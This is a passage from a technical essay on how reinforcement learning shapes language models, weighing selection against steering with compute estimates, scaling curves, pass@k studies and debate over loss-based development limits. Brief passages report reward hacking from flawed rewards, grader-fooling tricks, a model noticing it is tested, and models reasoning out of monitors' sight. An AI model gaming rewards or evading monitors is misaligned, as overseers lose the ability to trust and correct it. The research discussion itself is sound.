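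Picking the best of $n$ answers is also close to penalized RL. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that when $n$ grows exponentially with output length and the penalty is chosen to match, the divergence per token between the two policies shrinks to zero as outputs get longer. The same mathematics therefore covers choosing among samples, training under a penalty and training for a limited time. The outer and inner processes differ mainly in what the candidates are and how many it is practical to try.

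Developers can't afford many full-size runs. If final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending, the whole budget would have paid for about ten sets of them. The same calculation gives eight for Z.ai and four for MiniMax. Even if OpenAI had spent its entire budget on full-size candidates, choosing among ten would have supplied at most 2 bits.

The part of OpenAI's budget that didn't go to final runs would have covered about 940 trials at a hundredth of full size, and selecting the best could provide up to 8.4 bits. If quality is normally distributed across candidates, the best of ten full-size runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 940 small trials scores about 3.2 above the mean, but only part of that advantage carries over to full size, because small runs predict large ones imperfectly. Choosing among the small trials is better only if their results correlate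 with full-size results at about 0.5 or higher.

Selection adds up much faster over repeated rounds. Ten rounds of picking the best of eight take 80 trials and supply up to 17 bits, if each round builds on the last winner and the gains don't interfere with one another. A single round would need about 460,000 trials for the same result. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. If researchers across the field had to try ten ideas for each one that survived (a guess, for illustration), the 36 survivors represent about 120 bits of selection. The count covers pretraining and not RL, but developers accumulate RL recipes in the same way. Barnett also found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding innovations doubles each year.

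Developers can also use the results of selection as training data. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-$n$ answers. Several companies now train one final model on the outputs of RL-trained specialists. The results of one company's selection can also end up in another company's model. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Denain and Wu suggest that such borrowing might explain why MiniMax needed fewer experiments. Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit that explanation, and Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

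### What the outer choice can and can't determine

Choosing among runs supplies a few dozen bits, or even a few hundred, which is very little compared with the feedback within a run. Each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave the training algorithm at most one bit, indicating whether the answer was correct. Choosing among runs therefore can't teach a model mathematics, but it can settle a few consequential things, such as which reward to use, how strong the penalty should be and when to stop.

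Choosing among runs also works only if the runs differ. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Picking the best of any number of samples supplies at most 1 bit, because the model has no third output that might be better still. If half of a developer's runs have some fault, choosing a run without it is easy and supplies 1 bit. If 999 runs in 1,000 have it, avoiding it would take about 10 bits and hundreds of full-size runs, which no developer can afford. The developer would have to change the reward or the tasks instead. If the steering view is right that runs from one base model stay close together, repeating the same run with a different random seed gives the developer little to choose from.

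The best-of-$n$ count assumes blind draws, but researchers look at why a run failed and design the next one accordingly, so they can get more bits out of a given number of trials than the table allows. This makes the outer process partly a controller too, as Demski's argument about clever search would predict. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling compute alone speeds progress up by only about 37%, because extra compute is less useful without more ideas to test.

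The weakest part of the nested view is its claim that only steering happens within a single run. The replicator equation describes selection among behaviours inside one run, and researchers have begun to measure it there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, which breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait during RL into the training pressures that caused it. The paper tests the method across several RL setups and models. If such pressures are strong in long runs, selection accounts for more of what happens within a run as RL budgets grow, and the nested view describes short runs better than long ones.

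## What a unit of reinforcement learning compute buys

How far selection pressures can take a model depends on how many attempts an RL run makes and how much the training algorithm learns from each. The selection view requires RL compute to produce a wide search. Under the steering view, returns should flatten as RL uses up what the base model already has.

### How many attempts a run at parity can make

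The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any real model. Suppose a developer pretrains on $10^{13}$ tokens, and count one forward pass through the network as 1 unit of compute per token. Training on a token then takes 3 units, so pretraining uses 3 per token and RL uses 4, including 1 to generate the token. If the developer gives both stages equal compute, the number of RL tokens is

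$$\frac{3 \times 10^{13}}{4} = 7.5 \times 10^{12}$$

That is enough for 750 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, about 140 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. This allows 7,500 tries per task if they are spread evenly over 100,000 tasks.

If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the model gets about 7,500 tries at each task. A solution that it produces on average once in 7,500 tries then has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. The chance falls to about 10% for a solution ten times rarer, and to under 1% for a one-in-a-million solution. This amounts to a blind search of about 13 bits per task (log₂ 7,500), and behaviours much rarer than that seldom appear. Longer rollouts narrow the search because the same compute allows fewer tries.

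| Tokens per rollout | Rollouts at parity | Tries at each of 100,000 tasks | Width of the search per task, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 billion | 75,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 750 million | 7,500 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 75 million | 750 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5 million | 75 | 6 |

Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on rollouts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the table's lower rows apply to software agents. The table also assumes that RL and pretraining use equal FLOP. With equal GPU-hours, RL would get about half as many rollouts at the middle of Denain and Wu's utilization ranges. A developer can widen the search by using more compute, but ten times as much RL compute adds only 3.3 bits per task. If RL and pretraining compute start out equal, that increase multiplies the compute of the whole run by 5.5.

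The limit is looser for behaviours that can appear on any task. A habit such as rereading the question, or a trick that fools many graders, has 750 million chances to appear, so a model that shows it once in a million attempts would show it about 750 times. At R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step, it would appear about once every 2,000 steps, and each appearance would reinforce it only slightly. Still, RL can search much more widely for general habits than for the solution to one hard problem.

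The count is also based on the model's starting success rates, which training is meant to raise. If success on easier problems makes the steps of a harder one more common, the model can reach solutions that were initially far too rare for a 13-bit search to find, because the budget limits only how rare the next step can be.

### What one rollout teaches

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* examines how much the training algorithm learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the network gets a correction on every token, whereas in RL on a checkable task it may write 10,000 tokens or more before getting one bit of feedback on whether its answer was right. In a later essay, Ord estimated that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

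The illustration gives a similar ratio. Its 750 million rollouts supply at most 750 million bits, or about 94 megabytes. If each pretraining token supplies even one bit, $10^{13}$ tokens supply about 13,000 times as much.

A rollout supplies a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected information is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

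The outcome of a pass-or-fail attempt carries an average of 0.34 bits when the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, 0.08 bits at once in 100, and about 0.00002 bits at once in a million. At the lowest rate, a million attempts supply about 21 bits in total, and singling out a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about 20. Pass-or-fail scoring can therefore provide enough information to single out a rare solution, but only after about as many attempts as blind search would need.

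Ord's ratio counts all bits equally, though some are more useful than others. Much of what a network learns from one more token of text concerns the choice of words, while the RL bit concerns whether the answer was right. If a model already succeeds once in a thousand tries, ten relevant bits are enough to make it succeed reliably. The shortage of information matters more when the model has to learn something new, because 94 megabytes is very little to learn from. To that extent, the information argument favours the steering view.

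Some developers now get more feedback from each rollout. Cursor did this for Composer 2.5 with textual feedback, inserting a short written hint at a point in the rollout where the model could have acted better, such as when it called a tool that didn't exist. The hint changed the model's probabilities for what to write next, and training then moved the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The ordinary reward still covered the whole rollout, but the hinted passage provided a correction on every token, much as pretraining does.

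A one-sentence hint may also turn a step that the model takes once in a million attempts into its first choice, and training can then reinforce that step without a million rollouts. But somebody, or some other model, has to know the better action and write it down, so this is closer to teaching than to search. It also fits the steering picture fairly well, because the improved behaviour comes from the same network with one more sentence in its prompt.

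### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord tried to estimate how much capability RL compute adds by comparing it with inference scaling, which means letting a finished model use more compute on each question, usually by writing a longer chain of thought. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and one against inference compute. The compute axes had no numbers, but Ord reads both as logarithmic and as covering a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

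A later chart, from the o3 launch video, shows nearly the same slope as the o1 chart. Four orders of magnitude more RL compute raised accuracy on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 5,600 times more compute rather than 10,000 times, but unlabelled axes can't be read precisely enough to distinguish the two.

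Ord also compared released models. If scaling RL compute 10,000-fold helps as much as scaling inference compute 100-fold, then 10 times the RL compute should help about as much as 3 times the inference compute, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens to match o3. Similarly, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule, because Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the same benchmark pattern.

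To compare RL with pretraining, Ord also converts training compute into inference, using estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI. These suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute, about the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching one such step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord calculates that doing this from Grok 4's level would mean replacing every one of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. The millionfold figure depends on three rough conversions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. But even a ten-thousandfold increase would be out of reach for a run that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

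The straight lines on these charts may reflect the sampling limit. Suppose the starting success rates on a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly, on a log scale, from one in ten to one in a million. If RL learns a task only after sampling enough successes, each tenfold increase in budget lets it learn tasks with success rates ten times lower, and raises accuracy by the same amount. This is a guess, but it matches the plain policy gradient, whose learning time grows in proportion to how rare an option is. Under the replicator equation, accuracy would rise much faster.

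Ord estimates that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from inference. RL raised accuracy somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but its larger effect was to let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. On this reading, the RL compute gave the model a general skill at working through problems, and the model searched for each answer later, when a user asked a question.

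### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agreed that when a model can solve a task with more inference, extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve. But it thought Ord had too little evidence for his figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, Ord had only a few points to estimate the slopes from, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

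Epoch AI's stronger argument was that the slope depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their ScaleRL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If the slope in Ord's charts also doubled, RL would need half as many tenfold increases in compute, or about 100 times more compute instead of the 10,000 times Ord calculated. Epoch AI acknowledged that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the comparison isn't direct. It also argued that OpenAI had little reason to save RL compute while RL was a small part of the total, and that developers had since found better and more varied tasks.

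This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure, but a weaker reason to doubt the general pattern. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given score with less compute, but they don't necessarily remove the diminishing returns from running the same algorithm for longer. Epoch AI notes that much of the effort since o3 has also gone into applying RL to new kinds of work. Developers may therefore have used compute to broaden what their models can do when the same compute would have improved mathematics only slightly.

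Epoch AI also disputed Ord's view that a model that needs long chains of thought will stay expensive to use. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. After allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, and Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. It warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in real use, so part of this fall may not be real.

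One of Epoch AI's remarks goes against the steering view. Earlier models couldn't do some tasks with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluator METR, and more RL made them possible. Epoch AI thinks this happened mostly because RL taught models to use longer outputs productively. The remark doesn't establish whether the earlier models lacked the individual skills or only the persistence to combine them over many steps.

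The pace of progress is consistent with high returns to the first large increases in RL. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. Epoch estimates that the change came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1, so RL can't be the whole explanation unless that estimate is somewhat early. METR's measure of how long a task models can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024, which fits better. Both changes came while RL compute was growing from almost nothing, so they are weak evidence about returns beyond parity.

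### Curves that flatten

Controlled experiments don't have the problem of missing axis numbers. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with RL compute, mostly by training a language model with 8 billion weights to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems not used in training and recorded the average pass rate.

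The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ the pass rate at the start and $A$ the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, it closely predicted the result at 100,000.

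The table applies the formula to two ceilings, 0.61 and 0.52. The other numbers are invented for illustration, with $R_0$ = 0.2, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000 GPU-hours and $B$ = 1.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.61 | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 36% |
| 100,000 | 57% | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 61% | 52% |

In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds 17 points, and the next tenfold increase adds 3. Ord also expected the straight lines on OpenAI's charts to be the central part of an S-curve, so extending them by several more orders of magnitude would probably overstate what RL can do on the same tasks.

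Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer. This helps because generator and trainer GPUs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Changing the formula for the weight update also raised the ceiling well above what DAPO's formula reached. The order of the tasks and how advantages were normalized mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that did better on small budgets did worse on large ones.

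The steering view predicts flattening returns, but a ceiling that depends on numerical precision can't be a property of the base model alone, so some of the flattening that researchers have seen in RL must come from flaws in their methods. Other results fit the steering view better. A larger starting model, a version of Meta's Llama 4, had a substantially higher ceiling. The training also used no penalty for distance from the starting model, so such a penalty can't have caused the flattening.

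Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems. A model can run out of things to learn from a fixed set of problems while it still has plenty to gain from new ones. Their curve therefore describes more compute on the same tasks, and a frontier developer that keeps adding harder tasks may see gains continue for longer. Proponents of the selection view would say that the developer's case is the relevant one, since they expect returns to continue only where a good reward exists.

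Scaling laws of this kind may not exist for every task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They found the best batch size, learning rate and network size for small budgets, and used these to predict the best settings for a budget ten times larger. The predictions were good. In Craftax, for example, the predicted settings earned an average score of 63.5, against 64.8 for the best settings found by trying many.

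Average score was hard to predict, because a game's points need not rise smoothly as an agent learns. Zheng and colleagues had more success with a version of chess's Elo rating, in which two agents play the same levels and the higher score wins each level. The rating rose by about 241 points for every tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by about 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the compute of another beats it on roughly four levels out of five. An agent they then trained with $10^{19}$ FLOP, a hundred times the budget of their main tuning experiments, set a record on Craftax.

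Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in arbitrary environments. In Craftax, the best network size generally grew with compute but shrank over part of the range. They connect this to ray interference, in which an agent learning several skills gets better at one and so collects more experience of it, which holds back the others. Pretraining has no equivalent, since the text stays the same whatever the network has learned.

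These were small networks with no pretraining, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. The warning probably does apply in some form, because language models also generate their own data during RL. A curve fitted to mathematics problems may not predict returns on software projects or scientific research, where the useful skills and the rewards are different. Zheng and colleagues also let the network grow with the budget, by about 2.7 times for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer that runs RL on a finished base model can't enlarge the network this way, which may be one reason to expect gains to level off earlier.

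### Similar pretraining, different capability

Two posts from late 2026 give direct evidence of how much post-training adds to frontier models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so differences in ability between models with the same loss show the effect of post-training.

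The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the figures from Kaplan's post. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
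| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites the same pair and credits much of the gain to RL. Among the Claude models, the largest step came with 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

Combining these scores with the compute estimates allows a rough comparison of the gains from RL and pretraining. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points with RL compute of about 1% of pretraining, if Ord's estimate is right. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 added another 6.5 points, and the tenfold increase in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 added 10. Pretraining therefore gained more per tenfold increase, but the RL increase raised the compute of the whole run by about 9%, while the pretraining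 increase multiplied it by about ten.

As in Ord's conversion, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute gives a larger gain here than a tenfold increase in RL compute, but the gap is smaller. Ord's conversion equates a hundredfold increase in pretraining with a millionfold increase in RL, so a tenfold increase in RL should give about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining. Here it gave about two thirds. One pair of comparisons isn't enough to establish the ratio. o3 may have gained from better tasks and longer reasoning as well as from more RL compute, and GPT-4.5 never had the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, but this doesn't affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models.

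The pattern continued at higher capability, though with smaller gaps. Claude Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4, while an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had nearly the same loss, 0.238, and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5 had a worse loss than the August model, 0.243, but scored higher, at 177.4. Some of these differences come from post-training changes other than the amount of RL, such as better data and recipes.

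In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He infers that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

This flat stretch may be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one uses longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and a better model can have the same loss per token as an older one. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artifact affects the graph's shape, but doubts it himself, though he notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out text. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is more reliable because those models shared a base and so presumably a tokenizer.

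Since early 2026, pretraining has been improving quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity (the loss) fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, as 机器之心 reports from the same METR analysis, so a given fall in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability. Capability gains in 2026 are also weaker evidence about RL than those of 2024 and 2025, because pretraining and RL were improving at the same time.

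Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score did, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web text or other data. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than a lower loss. RL is only one possible cause, since developers also train on the outputs of stronger models and let their models think for longer.

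### What this means for limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures to support a policy proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. According to 机器之心, he argued that loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and is available before RL, which may carry its own risks.

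Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what RL adds, so a limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Loss is also easy to distort, since a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss without making the model much worse after RL. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would lose the company almost nothing. To look weaker on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

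Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers to run very heavy RL on smaller base models, or even to slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to seek high scores in unintended ways. Kaplan also gave automated alignment audit scores, where lower means less misaligned behaviour, for four models that went through the same round of post-training. The scores improved with the size and strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

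Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to notice it was being tested. The evidence also compares base models rather than amounts of RL, so it doesn't show that heavier RL makes a given model worse. A stronger base model also carries a risk, because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. OpenAI found that its models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss fell. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models can improve too. Anthropic proposes to keep loss as an early warning and to add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

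How well a cap on loss would work depends on how far RL can replace pretraining, which Ord's figures also address. If a developer needs a million times more RL to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, heavy RL on a small base model is a poor substitute, and a cap would greatly slow capability growth. Kaplan's objection assumes that the substitute is good enough for developers to want it. Ivanov's estimate falls between the two and implies that a cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate would hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a cap left post-training and inference as the only ways to improve.

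## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the starting model lacked

A flattening curve could mean that RL has used up what the starting model could already do, or that the developer has run short of good tasks. The pass@k test is more direct. If the starting model, given many attempts, finds the same solutions as its RL-trained version, RL only made existing solutions more likely, which fits the steering view. If the starting model keeps failing, RL has found something new, though the starting model may still have had all the parts of the solution.

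### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most of the RL-trained models they used were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion weights, that open-source projects had trained with RL. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from each RL-trained model and from its starting model, with no worked examples in the prompt.

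The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each model had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and tested the result on 821 others.

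| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so much of the later learning was probably memorization. Pass@256 fell slightly throughout.

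The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, another RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20. Lucky guesses inflate AIME scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

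The test can detect new abilities. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat the base model at every number of attempts. RL produced no such improvement. When Yue and colleagues quadrupled the rollouts per problem, the gap with the base model narrowed but did not close. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature, so that its answers varied as much as the base model's, also failed to close it.

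This is good evidence for the steering view, but only in short runs. At 128 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem, 450 steps come to about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Each training problem got about 230 attempts, while the base model got 256 per problem in the test. The RL run was therefore very unlikely to find a solution that the base model would miss in 256 attempts, unless learning on one problem helped with another. In the earlier illustration of a run at parity, each task gets about 7,500 attempts. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would surpass the base model.

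In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 and 4 billion weights and varied the length of RL, running up to 32 passes through 100,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked after about 8 to 16 passes and then levelled off. Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell sharply after 4 passes, although the share of correct answers on solvable problems kept rising. They conclude that RL mainly makes the model more confident in answers it already gets right.

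Even so, RL raised pass@16 substantially overall. In one comparison, it raised a 1-billion-weight model's pass@16 on mathematics from 36% to 49%. That doesn't count against the steering view, because 16 attempts are too few to measure what a model can reach. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so RL can raise pass@16 a lot by making rare solutions common.

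Qi and colleagues also found that the gains from RL grew with the amount of mathematical text in a second round of pretraining. Without that round, RL sometimes left the model worse than supervised fine-tuning alone did. Additional general pretraining stopped helping at about 80 to 160 tokens per weight.

### Similar gains without any training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether sampling a base model differently could match RL's gains. If RL only sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely answers likelier, then sampling from a sharpened distribution should work about as well. They used the power distribution, which gives each answer $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's probability. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

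Lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole answers. Suppose a model opens a solution in way A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it opens in way B and splits evenly among three endings. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling picks B 69% of the time, because it weights the openings by 0.6² and 0.4². The power distribution weights whole answers, with 0.4² for A and 0.2² for each of B's three endings, so it picks A 57% of the time.

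Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, because that would require summing over every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the old and new versions' probabilities under the base model to decide which to keep. After ten rounds of this, the model writes the next 192 tokens and the process repeats. The method uses no reward, answer key or training data.

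The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RL version had trained on problems like those in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

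On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gave about two thirds of RL's gain, and power sampling gave almost nine tenths. When Karan and Du allowed many attempts, the power sampler matched the base model, but the RL-trained model did not. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B. Their third model, Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor comparison because RL barely changed its MATH500 score and lowered its HumanEval score from 21% to 13%.

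Korbak and colleagues' formula helps explain this. The power distribution is the best policy under a penalty when the reward is the base model's own log-probability, with $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$, or one third here. So the sampler's reward contains no information from outside the base model, yet the sampler recovered most of what RL on checked answers achieved. For these models and benchmarks, this strongly supports the steering view.

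When the base model prefers a wrong answer, sharpening can't help and will usually make a correct answer less likely. RL with a reward based on checking answers can reverse that preference. Karan and Du's sharpening method also needs more compute as answers get longer. It generated about 9 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens, and at the same settings it would generate about 130 times as many for answers of 10,000 tokens. Their result therefore provides little evidence about long reasoning, where RL should matter most under the selection view.

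### Combining old skills

On the selection view, the best explanation of how RL reaches very rare solutions is that the model practises the steps on easier problems and then combines them. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. Their paper, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, claims that a model that has learned two operations separately can learn through RL to apply one to the result of the other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes their result as showing that RL composes pretrained skills into new ones, and cites it as the opposite of Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

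*Select and Improve* (2026) describes RL on problems that chain three to five algebra exercises, where each answer feeds into the next. The models had learned the individual exercises through supervised fine-tuning. RL greatly improved performance on the longer chains if the fine-tuning data also included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement if it included none. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding and concludes that in its own setting, RL strengthens the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it.

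Other experiments also support both sides. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on chained problems, in which the second problem uses the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. Adding two-problem chains to RL raised average accuracy on the longer chains from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The results probably differ mainly because *Composition-RL* rewarded solving combined problems during training and *OMEGA* did not.

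Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined what carries over to new problems in Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each expression as a tree whose branches were reusable subtasks. After RL, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, using tree shapes they had not seen before. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first, and stayed weak on trees with most of their operations on the right-hand side.

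Both views are consistent with these results. The individual skills came from earlier training, which fits the steering view. But a combination of skills can be extremely rare even when each skill is common, and RL on the right tasks made such combinations routine. This depended on the developer supplying either examples of combining skills or rewards for doing so.

### From zero to nearly always

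In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems that the starting model could not solve at all. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in any pretraining text. The prompt explained the language.

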